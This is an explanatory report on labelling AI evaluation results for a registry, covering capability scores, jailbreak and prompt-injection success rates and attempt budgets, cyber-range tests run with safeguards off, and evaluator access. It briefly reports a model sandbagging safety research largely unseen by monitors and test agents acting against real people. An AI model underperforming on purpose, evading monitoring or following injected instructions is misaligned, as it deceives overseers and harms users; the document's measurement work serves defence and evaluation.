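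These tasks were research work, not tests of dangerous abilities, so the same gap may not appear in those tests. If it did, it would matter more, because an underestimate could make a dangerous system look safe. The registry should link to the exact instructions where it can. If it can't publish them, the entry should at least give the purpose the model was told.

### The labels for a capability result

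The table below lists the labels that a capability result needs in addition to its identity labels. The example is an invented score of 62% for the March version of Larch 3 on 200 programming tasks.

| Label | What to record | Larch's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Name, version and the part used | CodeTasks 2.1, private set |
| Counts | Successes, failures, refusals and unfinished tasks | 124 solved, 61 failed, 5 declined, 10 unfinished |
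| Metric | Definition of the score, including its denominator and any success threshold | Solved tasks as a share of all 200 |
| Uncertainty | A range and what it allows for | 55% to 69%, for the choice of tasks |
| Harness | Software, version, tools and memory, and whether every model used the same one | Larch's agent-building tool 1.4; runs code, no web access; keeps reasoning |
| Effort and limits | Reasoning setting, limits per task and total cost | High; three hours per task; $900 |
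| Attempts | Tries per task and how the tester chose the answer | One |
| Grader | Who or what judged the answers, and any check for reward hacking | Automatic tests; staff reviewed 20 solutions |
| Exposure | When the questions became public, the end of the training data, and who has seen the private questions | Never public; training data end in December; Larch's test team has seen them |
| Framing | The purpose given in the instructions | Ordinary software work |

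The temperature and maximum output length from Evaluation Cards fit under effort and limits. For a METR result, the metric label would give the 50% or 80% threshold and the source of the human times. Larch would attach all ten labels to the score itself, because its chat app might have another score measured with a different harness.

Even complete labels won't always let a buyer rank two systems. Suppose a rival scores 70% on the same 200 tasks, and its entry's labels match Larch's except that the rival had four independent tries at each task. By the same reasoning as for the reverse-engineering test, the rival's one-try score could be anywhere from about 26% to 70%. Larch's 62% falls inside that range, so a buyer who needs the right answer on the first try can't tell which system is better until the rival publishes a one-try score.

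## Labelling tested threat models

A safeguard test measures how well a system resists people who want to use it for harm. Testers choose a set of goals, such as getting instructions for a particular fraud, and make one or more attempts at each. A judge, which can be a person or software, decides which attempts worked. The attack success rate is usually the share of goals that the attackers reached, although some testers use the share of attempts that worked. If Larch's testers make 100 attempts at each of 50 goals and reach three of the goals once each, the rate is 6% by goal and 0.06% by attempt.

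Larch could also lower its rate without improving its app. It could choose harder goals, hire less skilled testers, tell them less about its filters, give them less time or count only complete instructions as a success. The rate can also depend on the product surface. Anthropic found that its Claude Opus 5 model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where standing instructions cover safety, than through the programming interface without such instructions.

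The attacker may be the user or someone else. In jailbreaking, a user tries to get a system to comply with a forbidden request. In prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent reads while working for the user, who is then the victim. A system could resist one of these attacks well and the other badly.

### When two rates are comparable

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use a medical trial to explain the problem. Suppose 65% of patients survive for three years on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. Doctors use these rates to estimate the probability of survival in the larger population of future patients. If the researchers had followed one group for two years and the other for three, the comparison would be invalid however many patients took part.

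An attack success rate is also an estimate, and Chouldechova and colleagues argue that testers often fail to specify what it estimates. A proper threat model would define what counts as success, which goals are of interest and how likely each is to come up. It would also define the attacker's resources, information and constraints. Testers also need a rule for combining several attempts at a goal into one result. Together, these choices define the probability of a successful attack that the rate is meant to estimate.

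Two rates are comparable if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate accurately measures its own probability (measurement validity). A confidence interval can't establish either condition, because it covers only random sampling error. A precise definition is also not enough. For example, defining an unsafe answer as one that contains the word "hibiscus" would be precise but useless for measuring safety.

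### Rates with different attempt budgets

One comparison that fails the first condition is Huang and colleagues' test of two attack methods on the language model Llama 2 13B Chat. Their own method had a success rate of 0.89 and an older one 0.31, and they concluded that theirs was more effective. But with their method they collected 392 answers to each harmful request and used the most promising one, while with the older method they collected only one. A request with a 1% chance of success on each independent try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Their method may well be better, but these two rates are poor evidence for it.

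Chouldechova and colleagues ran an experiment to measure how much the extra tries contributed. They put 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models under 49 combinations of settings, such as temperature, and collected 49 answers to each request under each combination. The one-try success rate stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the answers became more random.

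This happened because the average did not show how individual requests changed. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from almost no chance of success to a small chance per try, which can add up to a large chance of succeeding at least once in 49 tries.

Repeating an unaltered request can rival elaborate attacks. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attack methods, allowing about 50 tries per request, with a baseline of one try at the unaltered request. Chouldechova and colleagues instead tried each unaltered request 50 times on Llama 2 7B Chat, at a very high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88% on that model, and most had stayed below 60%. The judges weren't identical, so this comparison is only approximate. Llama 2 is also an old model, and repeating a plain request may not work on a current one.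 Still, anyone who reports the best of 50 tries should compare it with 50 plain tries rather than just one.

### Goals and judges

Two tests with the same attempt budget can still fail the second condition. Chu and colleagues used 160 supposedly harmful requests, and between 31% and 52% of them succeeded on the first plain try, depending on the model. In some categories, up to 94% did. But a system could properly answer many of these requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a system is unsafe.

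The judge can also make two equally safe systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems produce harmful answers half the time and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's answers, but the measured rates of harmful answers are 46% and 60%. The counts below, for 100 answers from each system, produce these figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
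| Harmful answers | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful answers that the judge catches | 38 | 45 |
| Harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags | 8 | 15 |
| Correct judgements | 80 | 80 |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

If an entry includes the judge's error rates, readers can correct the measured rate, at least when each goal is tried once. Let r be the measured rate, t the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The true rate is (r − f)/(t − f). For System A this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16), or 50%, and for System B (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), also 50%. Readers need the error rates for each system, because the judge's overall accuracy is the same for both and can't account for the gap between their measured rates.

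Real judges can disagree enough to reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% according to an AI judge.

These problems are hard to fix afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many studies define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. They had to run new experiments because the existing records weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. A registry should therefore collect the result of every attempt as well as the final percentage, even if it has to keep the harmful text private. Testers who only want to find an example of a dangerous failure don't need a rate, so none of this applies to them.

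### Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025

People can drop a number's label the first time they repeat it. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. In computer use, where the model operates a computer through its screen, the reported rate was 0% even after 200 attempts.

The first three figures come from a test with 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes this test as a benchmark for agents that use tools, developed by the security firm Gray Swan, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* also attributes the figures to it. Anthropic reported a separate coding test, with much lower rates. The last column of the table gives the rate to expect if every attempt were independent and had the same chance of success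 as a single attempt.

| Test of Opus 4.5 | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Reported rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Tool use | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| Coding, extended thinking | 0.3% | 200 | 10.0% | 45% |
| Coding, standard thinking | 0.7% | 200 | 17.5% | 75% |
| Computer use, extended thinking | 0% | 200 | 0% | 0% |
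| Computer use, standard thinking | 0.71% | 200 | 28.6% | 76% |
| Computer use, standard thinking, added safeguards | 0.32% | 200 | 14.3% | 47% |

The attackers differed as well. Gray Swan took its benchmark's attacks from a public competition and kept those that worked on several models. The coding and computer-use tests used Shade, an automated attacker that adapts to the system it is attacking. The 63% therefore measures resistance to strong, ready-made attacks, and the 10% measures resistance to an adaptive attacker in a different setting. VentureBeat also credits Opus 4.5 with a roughly sevenfold improvement in coding over an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. This fits the two models' actual coding rates of 10% and 70%, but not the 63%.

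VentureBeat's comparison table lists the 4.7% in a row for coding attacks with one attempt, next to 89% for GPT-5 and 5% for OpenAI's o1. The 89% came from outside firms that tested GPT-5 before OpenAI patched it, and the 5% came from a test of malicious code. The article warns readers that such tests measure different things, but a registry that copied only the row would omit that warning.

The 0% in computer use also needs a label limiting it to extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons for longer. The other rates after 200 attempts, 28.6% and 14.3%, match four and two successes out of 14 goals. If there were 14 goals, a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. A small number of goals might also explain why Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking had a higher rate after 200 attempts with the added safeguards (92.9%) than without them (85.7%), which would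 be a difference of one goal out of 14.

Anthropic's browser test uses a different denominator. An automated attacker had 100 tries in each test environment, but the published rate is the share of encountered attacks that succeeded, because models take different routes through a website and may never reach some attacks. According to Anthropic, new safeguards cut this rate from 8.0% to 1.4% for Opus 4.5. If the model encountered all 100 attacks in every environment, 1.4% would mean an average of 1.4 successes per environment, but these could all be in a few environments or include at least one in every environment. The 1.4% is therefore not comparable with the 63%, although both tests allowed 100 attempts.

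Later results are hard to read as a trend. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an attack success rate of 0% in coding after 200 attempts, but 78.6% in computer use with extended thinking, where Opus 4.5 had 0%. The newer model may have been less resistant, but Anthropic had also said it would develop stronger attacks after Opus 4.5 resisted the old ones. A registry would need to list the attacker's version beside both results to help readers tell these explanations apart.

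The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports another 0%, across 129 browser scenarios. With that many, the true rate against the same attacker is unlikely to exceed about 2%, so this result is much stronger evidence than a zero from 14 goals.

### Why one attempt does not predict a hundred

In the table for Opus 4.5, the independence formula's prediction is roughly right for ten attempts at tool use but far too high for 100 or 200. This is probably because goals, like METR's tasks for GPT-5, vary widely in difficulty, so repeated attempts at the hard ones mostly fail. An attacker who learns from each failure has the opposite effect, because later attempts become more likely to succeed. The one-attempt rate isn't enough to estimate the size of either effect.

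An entry should include both rates because they matter for different threats. If 1,000 people's agents each read a web page containing one of Gray Swan's attacks, a rate of 4.7% implies that about 47 agents would follow the hidden instructions. The 63% rate matters more to a company that expects someone to attack its agent repeatedly.

A reader of the DP registry can use composition to limit the total privacy loss, even if an attacker chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, because each epsilon limits the worst case. The 4.7%, by contrast, is an average over particular attacks, and the next attack may be more effective.

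Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success on each of the first ten tries, then discovers a weakness and has a 50% chance on each later try. A test that stopped at ten tries would put the chance of at least one success at about 10%, but by the twentieth try the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded. If no attempt has more than a 4.7% chance, adding the chances shows that at least one of ten attempts will succeed at most 47% of the time. But an attacker who learns can exceed 4.7% on later attempts, and even if none does, the sum for a hundred attempts is 470%, which gives no useful limit because a probability can't exceed 100%.

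A developer can instead limit the number of attempts, for example by suspending accounts that keep making dangerous requests. This is a little like a privacy budget, with the same weakness as LinkedIn's separate budget for each analyst, because one attacker may use several accounts. The entry should state whether the testers faced the same suspensions as ordinary users. The test date, already an identity label, is especially important here because VentureBeat reports that the 89% for GPT-5 fell below 1% within two weeks as OpenAI patched the system.

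### Risk levels set by developers

Some entries would include a risk level as well as a success rate. Several developers have published frameworks that define levels of dangerous ability and the protections required at each level. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one, and the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has none.

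| Framework | Cyber level | What a model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
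| Google, version 3.1 | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | None | No cyber threshold |

These levels can't share a sortable column because OpenAI's definitions mostly describe what a model can do, whereas Google's describes how much harm it could add compared with a world without generative AI. A model that made human hackers far more productive but needed their guidance throughout might reach Google's level without reaching OpenAI's Critical. It is harder to say whether a model at OpenAI's High level would also reach Google's, because the answer depends on an estimate of expected harm.

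OpenAI uses "critical" for the higher of its two levels, while Google calls all its main thresholds "critical capability levels", including its only one for cybersecurity. Two models marked "critical" might therefore have quite different abilities.

Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems and the automation of research. It has no cyber threshold, but the system card for Opus 4.5 includes several cyber evaluations. The registry should therefore enter "no level defined", because a blank could suggest that the models have no cyber abilities or weren't tested for them. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 under its "AI Safety Level 3 Standard", which is a set of protections, not a measure of what the model can do. Anthropic's current policy relies mainly on arguments that a model is safe, not on numbered levels.

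Even a correctly copied level can mislead if the entry omits its status. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company could not rule out the Critical level for its coming Astra model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that by 1 September the company believed the model had reached that level. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes. An entry that recorded only "Critical" would hide the difference between the August precaution and the September finding. Readers might also take it as a verdict on the released product, although the level describes the model's ability, not how well the safeguards control it.

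A label needs the framework's name and version because definitions change. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and its published version history shows that the May version revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, words cyber risk differently, in terms of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks. A registry should therefore quote the developer's definition and let readers filter levels only within one version of one framework.

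### Recording what nobody tested

Readers can easily mistake a missing result for a good one. If the registry's software treats a blank as zero, a system that nobody has tested will top a list sorted from lowest to highest attack success rate. Averages can also favour whoever publishes fewer results. Suppose Larch publishes rates of 2%, 6% and 10% for three threats, while a rival publishes only one, 2% for the first. Larch's average is 6% and the rival's is 2%, although the two did equally well on the only threat they both reported.

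Every entry should therefore show the same list of threats and give each one a status:

- Tested, with a link to the result.
- Partly tested, with a note of what was left out.
- Tested, but the result is private.
- Not tested.
- Not applicable, with a reason.
- Unknown.

In VentureBeat's table, three of the four models have "Not published" as their rate after 100 attempts. That could mean nobody ran such a test or somebody kept the result private, and a buyer might reasonably worry more about the second. "Not applicable" needs a stated reason because a contributor could use it to hide a gap in testing. Larch could fairly choose that label for hidden instructions in web pages if its chat app can't open web pages, but not for fraud just because Larch never intended the app to be used that way.

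The registry shouldn't copy its list of threats from one developer. Google's framework, for example, includes harmful manipulation, which is not among the three categories that OpenAI tracks most closely. The list will also grow. When the registry adds a threat, older entries should show "unknown" for it until somebody updates them.

Broad names like "cyber" would hide gaps in testing, since a test of whether a system will write a deceptive email is little evidence of whether it can break into a network. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, advises companies to specify the attacker, the weaknesses and techniques involved, the stages of the attack and the likely impact. A public entry would have to leave out technical details that could help attackers, but it could still name the attacker, the stage and the harm.

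### The labels for a safeguard test

The identity labels cover the version tested, the date, the safeguards and the product surface. The table lists the other labels a safeguard result needs, using an invented test of Larch's chat app as an example.

| Label | What to record | Larch's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who attacks, what they want and who is harmed | A user wants help with fraud against other people |
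| Goals | Number and source, and any check that they are harmful | 50 requests; two reviewers agreed that each breaks Larch's policy |
| Attacker | Skill, knowledge of the safeguards, tools and time; name and version if automated | Five people with no special training or knowledge of the filters; one working day |
| Adaptation | Whether the attacker could learn between attempts | Yes; testers saw each answer before trying again |
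| Attempt budget | Tries per goal, and any suspensions | Up to 20; no suspensions |
| Counts | Goals reached at each budget, and total attempts | 1 of 50 on the first try, 3 of 50 within 20; 964 attempts |
| Metric | Definition of the rate, including its denominator | Goals reached at least once, as a share of all 50 |
| Uncertainty | A range and what it allows for | 1% to 17%, for the choice of goals |
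| Judge | Definition of success, who applied it, and error rates on this system | Usable instructions; a fraud investigator; caught 19 of 20 known harmful answers and wrongly flagged 1 of 50 harmless ones |
| Attempt records | Where they are and who can see them | Held by the registry; open to approved researchers |
| Coverage | Status of every threat on the registry's list | Fraud: tested. Cyberattacks: not tested. Hidden instructions: not applicable, because the app can't open web pages or files |
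| Risk level | Framework, version, area, definition, status and date | No level defined for fraud in Larch's framework 2.0 |

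## Labelling access conditions

An AI registry should record evaluators' access (what testers could reach) separately from users' access (who may use the deployed system, and on what terms). If one field held both, "access: restricted" could mean that the developer let outside testers see very little, which would be a reason to trust the results less. It could also mean that only vetted customers can use the system, so misuse is less of a concern.

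### The Zero Energy test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to measure how well AI systems can break into computers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth.

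A registry entry without scope labels might look like this:

| System | Zero Energy | Tester | External access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | AISI | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | AISI | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | AISI | Yes |

Readers could easily conclude that anyone with an OpenAI account can now have a model break into a well-defended company. The labelled entry for GPT-6.2 Astra below is based mostly on details from AISI's technical report, as reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

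| Label | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| Result | Gained control of the research systems in 12 of 12 runs |
| Version and date | Pre-release version, 10–13 November 2026 |
| Safeguards | Cyber safeguards off |
| Defenders | Automated protection on the computers, but no person or AI responding to the attack |
| Starting position | A machine with network access but no company account; a router error let it reach protected internal services directly |
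| Network | Small, with no cloud services or real users; security updates from before September 2026; some Windows protections off |
| Human help | None |
| Time and cost | Median of 15.4 hours and $168 |

This version supports the narrower but still worrying conclusion that, without its safeguards, the model could find its own way through a hardened network in which AISI had planted no weakness, as long as nobody was actively defending it. That is good evidence of what somebody with an unrestricted copy could do, and AISI said it supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating. Because the public version has its safeguards on, the test tells us little about what an ordinary customer could do. It also doesn't show that the model could have got in from outside, because the router error let it skip the intended first step of breaking into the network's outward-facing machines.

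Although several conditions favoured the attack, the 100% is not an upper limit on what the model could help an attacker do. Zorz reports AISI's view that a better harness, a bigger budget or a person guiding the model could all improve the results.

Only the version, date and safeguards in this table describe AISI's access to the model. The starting position describes the simulated attacker's access to the network and belongs with the threat model. If the registry had a single access field, a contributor might enter "no company account" in it, and readers could take that to mean that AISI had no special access to GPT-6.2 Astra.

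### What evaluators could reach

Developers often give evaluators an early version of a model, and sometimes more than one. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes AISI's tests of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, an easier simulated network. The earlier version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6. With so few attempts, that gap could be chance, but the later version also solved a simulated industrial control system that no previous model had solved. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier version of Mythos Preview and fewer than the later one.

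Testers should switch safeguards off to measure what a model can do, but they have to leave them on to measure how well the safeguards work. One report can contain both kinds of test. AISI's work on GPT-5.5 included cyber ranges and safeguard assessments, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The registry should therefore attach access labels to each result, not to the report or the evaluator.

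The tested system's access may also change. AISI's *Incident Report* from August 2026 says the institute tested models under "deliberately permissive conditions", with the open internet available and some safety filters off. After agents in one test acted against real people and organisations, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced tighter controls on internet access before most testing resumed. An agent that can look things up online has an advantage, so AISI results from before and after the change may not be comparable. The harness label should show what internet access the agent had.

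Four other parts of evaluators' access can affect a result:

- **Visibility of reasoning.** Evaluators who can read a model's private reasoning have a better chance of noticing that it held back. They may still miss it, as OpenAI's monitoring mostly did when GPT-6 Astra did weaker work on safety research.
- **Fine-tuning rights.** Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, for example to stop it refusing. If evaluators can't do this, they may record a refusal as a failure although the model has the ability. This matters most for a model that people can download, because anyone with enough skill and computing power can fine-tune it.
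- **Time.** GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, the model would have succeeded in at most 5 of its 11 completed runs, and the entry would show a rate below 50% instead of 100%.
- **Control over publication.** Suppose five outside teams measure attack success rates of 2%, 4%, 6%, 20% and 30%, and the developer blocks the two worst reports. The average of the published rates is 4%, while the average of all five is 12.4%. Every published number is correct, but together they make the system look three times safer than the full set does.

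Another reason to record time in full is that news reports tend to use the most striking number. The "five hours" in Constantin's headline came from a single run of GPT-6.2 Astra, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took nearly three times as long.

### Standards for evaluators' access

In September 2026, leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to their training, testing and deployment, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving this access to a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic argues that it can't make all the relevant information public because some would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are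 supposed to see that information and publish their evidence and conclusions. Readers can't see all of it themselves and have to rely on the evaluators, so they need to know how much the evaluators saw.

"Employee-like" is too vague for a label, since a company's employees don't all have the same access. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, is more specific in its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter, signed by more than 100 people, calls for evaluators to have the same access as a company's "highly privileged employees". They would get the systems, data, tools and physical spaces available to senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, and could speak candidly with staff one to one. The letter allows exceptions for sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

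European regulators have been working on their own list. The AI Act mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A draft of more detailed rules, which the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed in April, adds the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the computers that host the model, inspection of the system's state, and every level of access the company's employees have.

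A registry could turn these lists into separate fields. RUSI, a British security think tank, proposes shared language and access tiers in a paper that Google supported (RUSI, 2026). Tiers would make entries easier to filter, but a single tier couldn't show that a team had the weights for only two days, or that it had the model for months but never saw its reasoning. The registry should keep the separate fields even if it also shows a tier.

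The Forum's AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is the closest thing to a general standard. Transluce's *Governance* describes it as a standard and checklist, published on 4 December 2025. Transluce, itself an evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum. The open letter cites work by Transluce, METR and SecureBio (which assesses biological risks) as early adoption of the standard.

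The evaluator SecureBio withholds dangerous information and protected intellectual property from publication, but developers may not redact its results to hide a model's performance or unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts something, it indicates whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. A registry could copy this last rule directly, because readers can then learn whether a redaction matters without seeing the deleted passage.

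Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has serious gaps. He says its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation. He imagines an evaluator who worries that anything less than a glowing report will mean no more invitations. The open letter calls for protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after unflattering findings, but funding doesn't restore access once a developer withdraws it. A label can't remove this pressure, but it could at least show whether the evaluator has a guaranteed right to test the next model or depends on the developer's goodwill.

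Full access also doesn't guarantee a thorough test. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators have too few resources or their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions. An entry should therefore give the number of evaluators and the time they spent, as in this invented outside test of Larch 3:

| Label | What to record | Larch's entry |
|---|---|---|
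| Model access | Account, programming interface or weights | Programming interface |
| Reasoning | Full, summarised or hidden | Summarised |
| Fine-tuning | Whether evaluators could train the model further | No |
| Other information | Documents, internal systems and staff | Larch's own test results; interviews with two engineers |
| Time and people | Dates, number of evaluators and any limits on use | 1–14 March; three people; no limits |
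| Publication | Who could remove, delay or block what, and whether any removals matter | Larch could remove customer data and attack instructions; removals did not affect the conclusions |
| Future access | Any agreement about later tests | None; Larch decides each time |

The version, date and state of the safeguards are already identity labels. Most of these details can be public even when the test itself has to stay private, because an attacker learns very little from knowing that testers had two weeks and couldn't fine-tune the model. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to explain why they developed a test and which contexts its results apply to. AISI summarises the same guidance as favouring openness while still withholding dangerous data and details of successful attacks.

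### Who may use the system

Users' access has four broad levels. With open weights, anyone can download the model, run it without the developer's filters and make as many attempts as they can afford. Through a public interface, anyone can open an account, but the developer can filter requests and suspend users. With vetted access, customers must pass a check before they can use the system. If a system is for internal use only, the main concerns are theft, misuse by staff and the system's own behaviour.

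People at the same level can still face different conditions. OpenAI can make GPT-6 Astra refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A registry should record which type of account such a figure applies to. Testers could also change their own access by accident, because repeatedly asking for help with cyberattacks may make them look high-risk. If the developer flagged their account halfway through a test, the later attempts would be made on a stricter system than the earlier ones.

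OpenAI's 91.5% measures how often the model refuses forbidden help. It doesn't conflict with the 100% on Zero Energy, because AISI switched the cyber safeguards off to measure how often the model could take over a network.

The terms of use that cover regional availability, rate limits and data retention also matter. Buyers can't get a system that isn't available in their region. Rate limits affect how quickly an attacker can use up an attempt budget. At 20 requests a day, one account would need five days to make 100 attempts, but five accounts could make them in one. Data retention affects confidentiality and can also affect safety. OpenAI has improved its safeguards' ability to use context from several conversations, which could reveal somebody who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces. If a customer's contract prevented the company from storing conversations, such a safeguard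 might have nothing to compare.

Suppose Larch has a second product, a tool for security firms with most of the filters removed, and testers tried the same 50 fraud requests on both products.

| | Chat app | Security tool |
|---|---|---|
| Users' access | Public interface | Vetted customers |
| Number of users | 5 million | 2,000 |
| Region | 90 countries | United Kingdom |
| Rate limit | 100 requests a day | None |
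| Data retention | 30 days | None |
| Available from | 10 March | 2 April |
| Attack success rate | 6% | 60% |

The app would probably help more fraudsters than the security tool, but readers who saw only the last row would think the tool was ten times as dangerous. If one user in 10,000 wants help with fraud, the app has 500 would-be fraudsters and the tool probably has none. If the attack success rate is each fraudster's chance of success, the app would help about 30 of them, and the expected number for the tool is 0.12. Vetting may reduce the tool's number further. The registry should still show the tool's 60% rate, labelled "vetted customers", because it is the better guide to what a thief could do with a stolen account.

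Comparisons of ability need the same label. Without it, a buyer who sorts models by score might choose one that is not for sale. Similarly, people who saw Maverick's rating on the Chatbot Arena couldn't download the version that was tested.

Labels for users' access also need dates. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before it was on sale, and OpenAI launched it within about a week of the test. An undated "not released" label would soon have been out of date, while "public" alone would wrongly suggest that AISI had tested what customers later received.

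### What carries over from the DP registry

The DP schema has no field for evaluators' access, presumably because a DP guarantee comes from a proof. Experts can check a proof from a full description of the algorithm, although they need more to confirm that the system works as described. The closest field is the justification, where Altman and colleagues suggest contributors explain whether and how anyone validated and verified the process. Designers of an AI registry have to create labels for evaluators' access largely from scratch.

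The Epsilon Registry's field for trust assumptions would work well in an AI registry, because an attack success rate, like an epsilon, applies only to people with certain kinds of access. The 6% rate for Larch's chat app, for example, doesn't apply to an employee who can switch off the filters. An AI entry should list each group of people who can reach the system or its weights, and link each group to the results that apply to it.

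The access type field would be much less useful. Almost every chat app and agent is interactive, so nearly every entry would have the same value.

The accompanying details field is more helpful. It covers how analysts share the privacy budget and whether they might pool results. The equivalent for AI is the rate limit for each account and whether the developer can tell when one person controls several accounts. Unlike separate privacy budgets, which add up to a limit on the total privacy loss, separate rate limits add up only to a number of attempts.

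## Choosing which labels are compulsory

An entry with one capability score, one safeguard test and one outside evaluation could need about 40 of the labels described so far. Many contributors would probably give up if the registry required them all, but making them all optional would let contributors leave out whichever ones made their results look worse. The designers therefore need a way to tell which labels are essential to readers.

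### Four questions to ask about a label

A designer can take any value in an entry, and any condition that might affect it, and ask:

1. Does the value change when the condition changes? If not, it needs no label for that condition.
2. Is the change as large as the differences between entries? If it is much smaller, the label can be optional.
3. Can a reader convert the value from one condition to another by formula? A formula makes entries with different labels comparable, but the reader usually needs the label to use it. If there is no formula, the registry's software shouldn't rank entries whose labels differ.
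4. Would a reader assume the wrong condition if the entry didn't state one? If hardly anyone would, the registry can publish a default and require the label only for exceptions.

For example, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares two sets of scores on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that come up in laboratory work. OpenAI had its models pick a single correct option for each question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires finding every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

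The answer format clearly matters, because the scores fell by 15 and 24 points while the gap between the models is only 9. No fixed adjustment converts one format to the other, since the two models fell by different amounts. A reader who knows the test in its recommended format would also wrongly assume that OpenAI's scores used it. The answer format should therefore be a compulsory label. OpenAI did state its format, and it published its report before SecureBio's recommendation came out. OpenAI also used a slightly different set of questions, which may explain part of the drop, so the version of the question set needs a label too.

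The formats are easy to mix up. Reed and colleagues add human experts' scores to a chart of Google's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on this test the experts had the harder format and the model had the easier one. Anyone who copied the two scores without the note about this under the chart would overestimate the model.

Often nobody has tested the same system under both conditions, so the designer has to guess how much the condition matters. Assuming a large effect is sensible for safeguard tests, because underestimating it could make a dangerous system look safe.

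Default values are safe only if contributors can't gain by leaving a field blank. If the registry assumed one attempt per task unless told otherwise, for example, a developer that had allowed ten could get a flattering score by not reporting the number.

### The questions applied to particular fields

| Value | Label | Convertible? | Compulsory? | Comparison that is invalid without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
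| Epsilon | Privacy unit and period | Usually, as an upper limit | Yes | A guarantee for one word with a guarantee for a person |
| Any test result | Version tested and state of its safeguards | No | Yes | A model alone with the app built around it |
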